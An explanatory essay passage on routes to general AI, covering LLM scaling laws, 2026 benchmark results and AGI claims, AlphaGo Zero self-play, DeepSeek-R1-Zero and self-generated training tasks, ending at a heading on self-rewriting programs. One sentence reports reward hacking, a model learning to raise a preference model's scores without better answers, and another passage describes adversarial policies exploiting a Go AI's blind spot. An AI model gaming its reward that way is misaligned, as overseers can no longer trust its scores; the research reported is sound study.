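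The mathematics behind the conjecture shows that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program. But in the proof, the program does this by going through every possible string of code in order and accepting every change, which would take far too long to be a practical way to become intelligent. A proof in the other direction shows that a system needs a complete internal description of itself to be able to make any change to any part. This proof assumes that nobody gives the system its own code, but a coding agent can read its own files. A useful self-improver also doesn't need to be able to make every possible change.

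Present language models don't have a self-model of this kind. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, but its underlying network has far too many parameters for the agent to read and understand in the same way. This may be a serious handicap. However, the conjecture is about how a program is built rather than how intelligent it is. A one-line program with no intelligence can print its own source code, and natural selection produced human beings without any organism having a complete model of itself.

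## Large language models: the direct route in practice

The AI models of 2026 are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text. Companies trained each generation with more text and far more computing power than the last, rather than writing a small program and waiting for it to improve itself. These models are by far the most capable systems the direct route has produced.

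### How to make a base model

Developers start with a huge collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code. A program cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developers then set up a network whose parameters are random numbers. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, an untrained network gives each about one chance in 50,000.

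During training, the network gets the start of a real passage and predicts the next token. The training program calculates how each parameter affected the probability the network gave to the actual next token, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Repeating this across the whole collection, which for recent models runs to trillions of tokens, produces a base model.

Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge, including common sense. A network can continue "The ink is in the" better if it has learned that ink goes in pens, the kind of fact Cyc's staff spent decades typing in. Each passage already contains the correct next words, so nobody has to mark the predictions. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* calls the resulting models "compressed distillations" of humanity's collective intelligence.

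Earlier weak systems started with very little. AM had 115 concepts, and Cyc had half a million entries after five years of work. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on 300 billion tokens. Next-token training doesn't need the hand-written knowledge that Cyc started from, but it takes far more text than a person could ever read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about 6 billion words in seventy years.

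A base model is awkward to use because it only continues text. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. So developers train it further. For a 2022 project called InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's own answers, then trained versions of GPT-3 to give the kind of answer the contractors preferred. People liked the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters better than those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. Developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers.

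### What more computing power buys

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. Formulas of this kind are known as scaling laws. Theirs was

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the text. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

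The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The second term is then about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, for a loss of 1.94, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the loss would fall to 1.81 and that probability would rise to about 16%. This would halve the part of the loss above 1.69. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the improvement would take a hundred times as much computation, and halving that part again would take about another hundredfold increase.

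These returns diminish steeply but predictably, which made it easier for companies to justify spending more. But the formula doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. A small fall in average loss can come with a large improvement at arithmetic or programming.

Companies did spend more. Published figures and outside estimates put the computation for GPT-1 (2018) at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10²¹, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, so each model took roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Each processor can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. If 100,000 of them ran for three months at 40% of full speed, they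 would do about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, about 400,000 times the figure for GPT-2. The three months and the 40% are assumptions, so the real number could be several times higher or lower.

### The early models were far from human level

If GPT-1 counts as the first-generation system of this design, that generation was far below human level. After OpenAI trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, it still needed separate training on labelled examples for each task. GPT-2, trained on eight million web pages, could attempt tasks without this extra step but usually did them badly. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, and its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three random sentences from the article.

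GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. It added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 9% of five-digit sums right. In 2021 OpenAI researchers gave it 164 short programming problems, and it solved none. A model of the same design, trained further on public code, solved 28.8%. By 2023 GPT-4 solved 67%, and OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam.

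The zero score matters most for the choice between direct construction and self-improvement. A system that can't write a ten-line function can't rewrite its own training program. If OpenAI had stopped work in 2020 and left GPT-3 to improve itself, GPT-3 would not have improved. People got past this stage by collecting more code and building larger models. Google researchers introduced the basic network design, the transformer, in 2017. It changed comparatively little from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and GPT-2 played no part in designing GPT-3.

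In practice, people learned that large language models would work, and how to build them, by training weaker ones first. Even the scaling law came from hundreds of small models. GPT-1 may have been weak only because it was small, since the same learning method seems to work for GPT-4. If so, a team with enough hardware could have built something like GPT-4 at the first attempt. But nobody in 2018 had the hardware, the text or good reason to think it would work.

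### Attempts to score generality

*A Definition of AGI* takes ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and awards up to 10 points for each, so a highly proficient, well-educated adult would score 100. It gives GPT-4 a score of 27 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
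| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The two scores of zero for storing memories are the most important result. The tests include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and keeping to a format agreed that week. Developers often work around the problem by putting everything relevant into the text the model reads each time, but the paper argues that this doesn't scale to jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

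The total depends heavily on how the points are combined. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, yet according to the paper it would be seriously impaired. The geometric mean would be another reasonable way to average the ten scores, since it penalises severe weaknesses, and it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero because each scored zero on at least one ability.

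The tests may also measure different things in machines than in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this an open question that the tests' success with people can't settle. For instance, repeating a list of digits tests a person's limited memory, but a language model may still have the list in its input.

Both models are now old. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.5. This is clear progress in ten months, but the index compares models with one another and has no point marking the human level.

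### The strongest results of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says where the zeta function can equal zero, and the positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

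The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean, then ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of these programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The mathematician Rubinstein also ran four checks on the proof's 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

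Explaining the proof took longer than checking it. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide for human readers with help from three AI systems, but the guide still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language.

Claude had failed to solve the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis, that summer. Anthropic reported that the attempt produced only a smaller, unintended result about the zeta function.

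*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that in September an unreleased OpenAI model resolved a problem about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. GPT-6 Astra then turned the result into a form that a computer could check. The model that found the solution was more capable than Astra, so *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) cautions against counting the solution among Astra's own abilities.

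These results are far beyond an ordinary adult, and beyond nearly all mathematicians. However, mathematics has a near-perfect evaluator, because a proof checker can reject every wrong step, and most adult work has no such checker. In the Riemann case, Claude also had an expert working with it.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and everyday work

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning, using simple games with no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, Astra took fewer actions than the median person tested.

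An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level. Once Sol could retain its reasoning and compress long histories, it solved all six levels. The higher scores seem fairer, since human players are allowed to remember what they were thinking between moves. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with this kind of set-up by December.

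So Astra can learn a new game about as well as people can, at least while it is playing. It seems much worse at retaining what it learned, which employees must do to keep a job, however fast they learn. Astra invents its own shorthand for the rules of each game, but Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) notes that it discards the shorthand afterwards and can't build on it in the next task.

Reliability is another weakness. Huxiu reports that Astra can complete tasks of about 12 hours on its own with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. The same article describes a small shop in San Francisco run entirely by an AI. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much thought, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one case, and many human owners lose money too, but most adults would not approve leave so carelessly.

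Benchmarks of practical work are harder to interpret. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Both scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but a score below 100% isn't necessarily below human level. For example, Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and no individual person would come close to that.

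### The dispute over whether AI has reached human level

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra's release as the start of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both run companies that profit from the claim. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked Brockman whether his statement was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI was now more of a mission or a spirit.

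Antikythera makes a more careful case for yes. The term AGI arose as a contrast to narrow programs such as chess engines. A language model can attempt any task that someone can describe, so the paper holds that AI became general when developers started pretraining such models. On this view, everything since has been improvement in degree, and any later threshold is arbitrary. That's a reasonable account of "general", but a system can be general without being human-level. GPT-3 would count as an AGI on this account, and it couldn't reliably add five-digit numbers.

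In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argued in early 2026 that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but still worse than almost all people at others, which rules out AGI on the most prominent definitions. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra a genuine advance but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. He and Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

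Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers warn Astra's records depend on heavily optimised instructions. That may explain some results, but Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the standard set-up that ARC Prize uses for every company's models.

Huxiu argues for a different reason that no model has crossed the threshold, because if one had, the disagreement would have stopped. This isn't convincing, since the article itself describes four incompatible definitions of AGI, based on economic value, efficiency at learning, a profile of mental abilities, and help with research. People who use different definitions could go on disagreeing about any machine.

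Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the question of whether AI can reach human level is badly posed. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There is no neutral way to list these goals and environments or weight them, so for any formula that ranks minds on one scale, another equally plausible formula will rank them differently. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with surprising errors even where it is strong. Neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result in one field therefore shows whether a system has general intelligence.

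A single scale works somewhat better for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have studied this pattern for over a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using that research. AI models may show a similar pattern, since those trained with more computation tend to be better at most things. That would justify ranking models against each other, as Epoch AI does, but it wouldn't show where a person belongs in the ranking.

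Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no exact score could settle whether a model has reached human level. A rough answer is still possible, because some mixes of strengths and weaknesses fall short on any sensible weighting. The best models of late 2026 are close to human level but probably not there. They can do most of an ordinary adult's intellectual work when a task is self-contained, and they do much of it better. But learning a job over months is a large part of what adults do, and models that don't retain what they learn can't yet match it.

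### How much did earlier models help?

Up to GPT-3, large language models were built almost entirely by direct construction. People designed the networks, collected the text and decided what to try next. The base models made no decisions about their own training, and they were evaluated mainly against text that people had already written. They also got nearly all their knowledge from that text, and most of the people who wrote it did not know they were helping to build an AI.

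After that, developers began using earlier models to help build new ones, so the models of 2026 are partly a product of their predecessors. OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade answers during GPT-4's own safety training. Developers now use existing models to filter training text, write new examples and judge the output of newer models, and AI writes much of the code in leading laboratories.

However, language models could not contribute much to their successors until people had already made them strong programmers with a broad knowledge of the world. They contributed least while they were weak, which is the stage at which a seed AI was supposed to start improving itself.

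## AlphaZero and reasoning models: learning from their own attempts

Unlike the early language models, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, could improve on its own while it was still weak. It started by playing at random, learned only from games against itself, and passed the best human players within days. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first studied thousands of human games, but Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the new one as its own teacher.

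### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these estimates to explore what might happen next, mostly following moves that look good. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and the moves it favours are usually much stronger than the network's first suggestions.

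Those stronger moves become training data. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 10%. The search looks ahead and finds that A loses a large group of stones, so it uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. Training then moves the network's probability for B towards 75%, B's share of the simulations, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The updated network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games for the next round of training.

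For each position, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second as its suggestions come to match what the search found. A small extra term discourages very large parameters.

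The training process improves the network and also uses it to find further improvements, so each gain helps produce the next. But AlphaGo Zero could change only the network's parameters. DeepMind's researchers designed the network's architecture, the search and the training method, and these stayed fixed.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

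For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network on human experts' moves. This network started out stronger and was better at predicting what experts would play, but AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself, was beating it within a day of training. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero had still played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. It learned about ladders only much later, although people learn these long capturing sequences early on.

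### The same method in chess and shogi

AlphaZero, a more general version, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report these results against the strongest programs available:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
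| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

The training times are short because DeepMind used so much hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip.

AlphaZero's method was fairly general, but each system it produced could play only one game. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the chess network couldn't play shogi, and nothing it had learned helped the shogi network.

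### Why starting from nothing worked

Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds a move, so it could finish a game in a minute or two, and it could play many games at once. The rules also determine the winner of each game, and unlike EURISKO's heuristics, AlphaGo Zero had no way to change its own score.

Self-play needs no minimum level of ability to get started, because a weak player faces an equally weak opponent in itself. Even when both sides play randomly, one can still win, so the first games contain some information about which moves are better. As the player improves, so does its opponent.

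Most jobs have none of these advantages. In nursing, for example, nobody can simulate a million careers overnight, and there is no fixed rule for scoring a nurse's work.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even in Go, self-play tests a program only in the positions its own games reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an opponent purely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

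The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

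*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions like these to the program's training. The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds, and also built a Go program with a different kind of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three. One won 81% of games against the nine-round defender, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train that defender.

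Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. An opponent identical to the player has the same blind spots, so it never exploits them. AlphaGo Zero did improve, but a program can beat every version of itself and still have a weakness that a novice could learn to avoid.

### STaR: keeping the answers that worked

A language model can also learn from its own attempts if something can check them. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question. When it gets a question wrong, the researchers give it the correct answer, and it tries to write reasoning that leads to it. A program keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, the researchers train the model on those, and the process repeats.

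A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of common sense this way, against 60% when trained to answer without reasoning. But GPT-2 couldn't improve with this method, even on arithmetic, because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it played Go against an equally weak copy of itself, so it could win games from the start.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

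In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes doing this on a much larger scale. It started with a base model of 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained that model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and called the result R1-Zero.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. A simple program marked the answers by comparing final maths answers with known solutions and running code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between two labels, but no reward for the content of that reasoning. It saw no human solutions at this stage.

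The training method then compares the 16 answers to each question with one another. An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about solving that problem.

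The model's starting ability therefore matters a lot. If it has a 15% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include at least one success about 93% of the time, but if its chance is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, producing 5.3 million answers, close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both scores after training were well above the average human contestant's.

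The answers also got longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as the model checked its work and tried other approaches more often. At one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek presents this as the model developing its own ways of reasoning.

However, the base model had already been trained on plenty of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether those answers mattered, DeepSeek used a base model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After similar training, that model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for an ordinary chat version. So a model can improve somewhat without copying another reasoning model, but this one had still learned from human mathematics.

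DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed. The models' answers became repetitive as they got longer, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. Size doesn't fully explain this, because *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that reached 56.4% on the same exam with the same kind of training. Xiaomi had trained its base model on an unusually large share of mathematics and code. A base model's knowledge seems to matter at least as much as its size.

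R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training, so R1 is less self-taught than R1-Zero.

DeepSeek also tried an AlphaZero-style search and gave it up. A Go player has at most 362 options per move, while a language model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens at every step. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a network to evaluate half-finished answers the way AlphaZero's network evaluates half-finished games.

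### Producing an answer and checking one

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 is harder than checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633, which takes one multiplication. When checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model can make many attempts, keep the good ones and learn from them.

The arithmetic shows what the checker has to contribute. Suppose a model gets a fraction *p* of its answers right. A checker accepts a fraction *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

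pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 30% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, then about 66% of the accepted answers are right, so training on them should help. With a perfect checker, all the accepted answers would be right. But if the checker is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, the share stays at 30%, and the model learns nothing about which of its answers are better.

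This is why a model can gain only where checking an answer is easier for it than producing one. A model that judges its own essay probably rates it highly for the same reasons it wrote it that way. The weakest model that Qi and colleagues tested on logic puzzles had this problem, so marking its own answers barely helped it.

R1-Zero wrote its own reasoning, but people had supplied most of the problems and their solutions. For problems without an answer key, DeepSeek used a second neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. It used this network only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training taught the model to get higher scores from the network without giving better answers.

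### Did the base model already know how?

R1-Zero solved far more problems at the first attempt than its base model. It may have learned to solve new problems, or become more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

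The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models could.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. A base model solves the first problem 2% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 60% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%. Yet with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving the first problem and a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

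Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On the AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

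Distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, did add new abilities. The distilled model in the study beat its base model however many attempts each was given. DeepSeek also found that a weak model improved more through distillation than by learning from its own attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1.

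Other researchers soon disputed the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that an attempt should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and found that trained models kept their lead by this standard. In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model didn't solve in any of its attempts.

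The starting model may also need help with the hardest problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little help from a teacher on problems at the limit of a model's ability raised its score over 256 attempts more consistently than plain reinforcement learning did. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026) takes the middle position that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

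More recent evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. Some of the gain came from finishing more answers within a length limit, and some came from getting more of the finished answers right. Solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and maths problem sets.

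The length limit can make a model seem to have learned more than it has. On problems where the trained models beat the starting models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. Some reported gains may not exist. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a small distilled model and found that most had not improved meaningfully.

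Yang's own training experiment did not show that giving a model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved helped it solve new ones. This result fits less well with the hopes for teacher help, though the experiment was small. Yang also tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, all of which had already learned from stronger reasoning models or gone through similar training. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading companies' models because the base versions are not public.

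Whether an ability is "already in the base model" is also a matter of degree. A Go player choosing moves at random could play a perfect game by luck, so with enough attempts AlphaGo Zero's starting network could do anything the final one could. The important limit is how many attempts are feasible. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 60% is a large practical gain, especially when nobody can check hundreds of answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference between the base and trained models to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

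Yue and colleagues show that training reasoning models on their own attempts is less open-ended than self-play. AlphaGo Zero faced a stronger opponent as it improved, but a reasoning model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of questions.

### Models that set their own problems

One solution is for the model to write the questions too. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, a system in which a single model invents short programming tasks and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system checks the answers by running the code.

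The model earns a reward for setting tasks of suitable difficulty. A task it never solves earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the model's success rate, so a task it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75 and one it always solves earns zero. This works a little like self-play, because the tasks should get harder as the model improves.

Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by about 5 points in programming and 15 in mathematics, without any questions written by people. Across both subjects, the average gain was about 6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 7-billion one and 13 for a 14-billion one. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, since all three models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The 14-billion model started strongest and gained the most, whereas a weak first system would need large gains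 from a poor start.

R-Zero, also from 2025, extends the idea to problems that no computer can check directly. One copy of a model sets maths problems and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The solver improved, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually right fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Absolute Zero avoided such errors because running the code always gave the true answer.

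### Learning without an answer key

Voting works because a model often gives the right answer more frequently than any particular wrong one. It raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7% without anyone marking its answers. Training a model on its most common answers stops helping once it gives the same answer nearly every time, and where the most common answer is wrong, training makes the mistake more common.

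Training can raise a model's score even without a useful reward. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a maths model at random, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards did not work on models from other families. They contained no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out habits that this model already had. An experimenter who saw only the rising score could easily have mistaken it for self-improvement.

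Even where self-marking helped in Qi and colleagues' puzzles, the gains soon shrank. According to the February survey, the choice of training algorithm matters less than the quality of the reward and of the base model. For work like writing or management, people still supply much of the reward, either directly or through models trained on their preferences.

### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and a model writes 1,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear. If it doesn't, a successor trained only on this sample would never use the word, and neither would any later model. Rare things disappear first, and over many generations the text becomes less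 varied.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that people don't usually delete the old data. They showed in a simple statistical model that if each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data is added to everything that came before, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its first-generation level. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if the data is replaced, but only about 1.5 times if it accumulates. In their experiments,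 small language models also didn't collapse when the data accumulated.

AI-written text need not ruin later models, because keeping real data in the training set stops them from getting worse. But to improve, a model needs new information, such as which of its answers a checker marked as right.

Something similar to collapse may explain why Yue and colleagues' trained models could solve fewer problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing no success. Training can't reinforce a solution that never comes up, and that solution may gradually disappear as training strengthens others. Yang cites 2026 work that attributes the loss to small groups missing rare successes.

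### General ability from experience alone

Some researchers still hope to reach general intelligence with AlphaZero's approach, using little or no human text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence. It aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and investors value it at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM" and its planned systems "superlearners".

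Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn something new, but he calls this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable". If he is right, a cure would address one of the main weaknesses of 2026 models, which don't retain what they learn on the job.

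A system that learns from experience in the real world needs a source of reward to replace the rules of Go, which determine who won. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton suggested rewards based on measurements, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. These are harder to fake than a person's approval, but they are slow and noisy. AlphaGo Zero got the result of a game within a couple of minutes, while a tutor may have to wait months for exam results, which may not show which lesson helped.

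Learning in simulation would be faster, but Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. An agent that starts with no human knowledge would also need some early successes to learn from. A Go player that moves at random wins about half its games against another random player, but an agent acting at random in an office would almost never finish a task.

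## The Gödel machine, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that rewrite themselves

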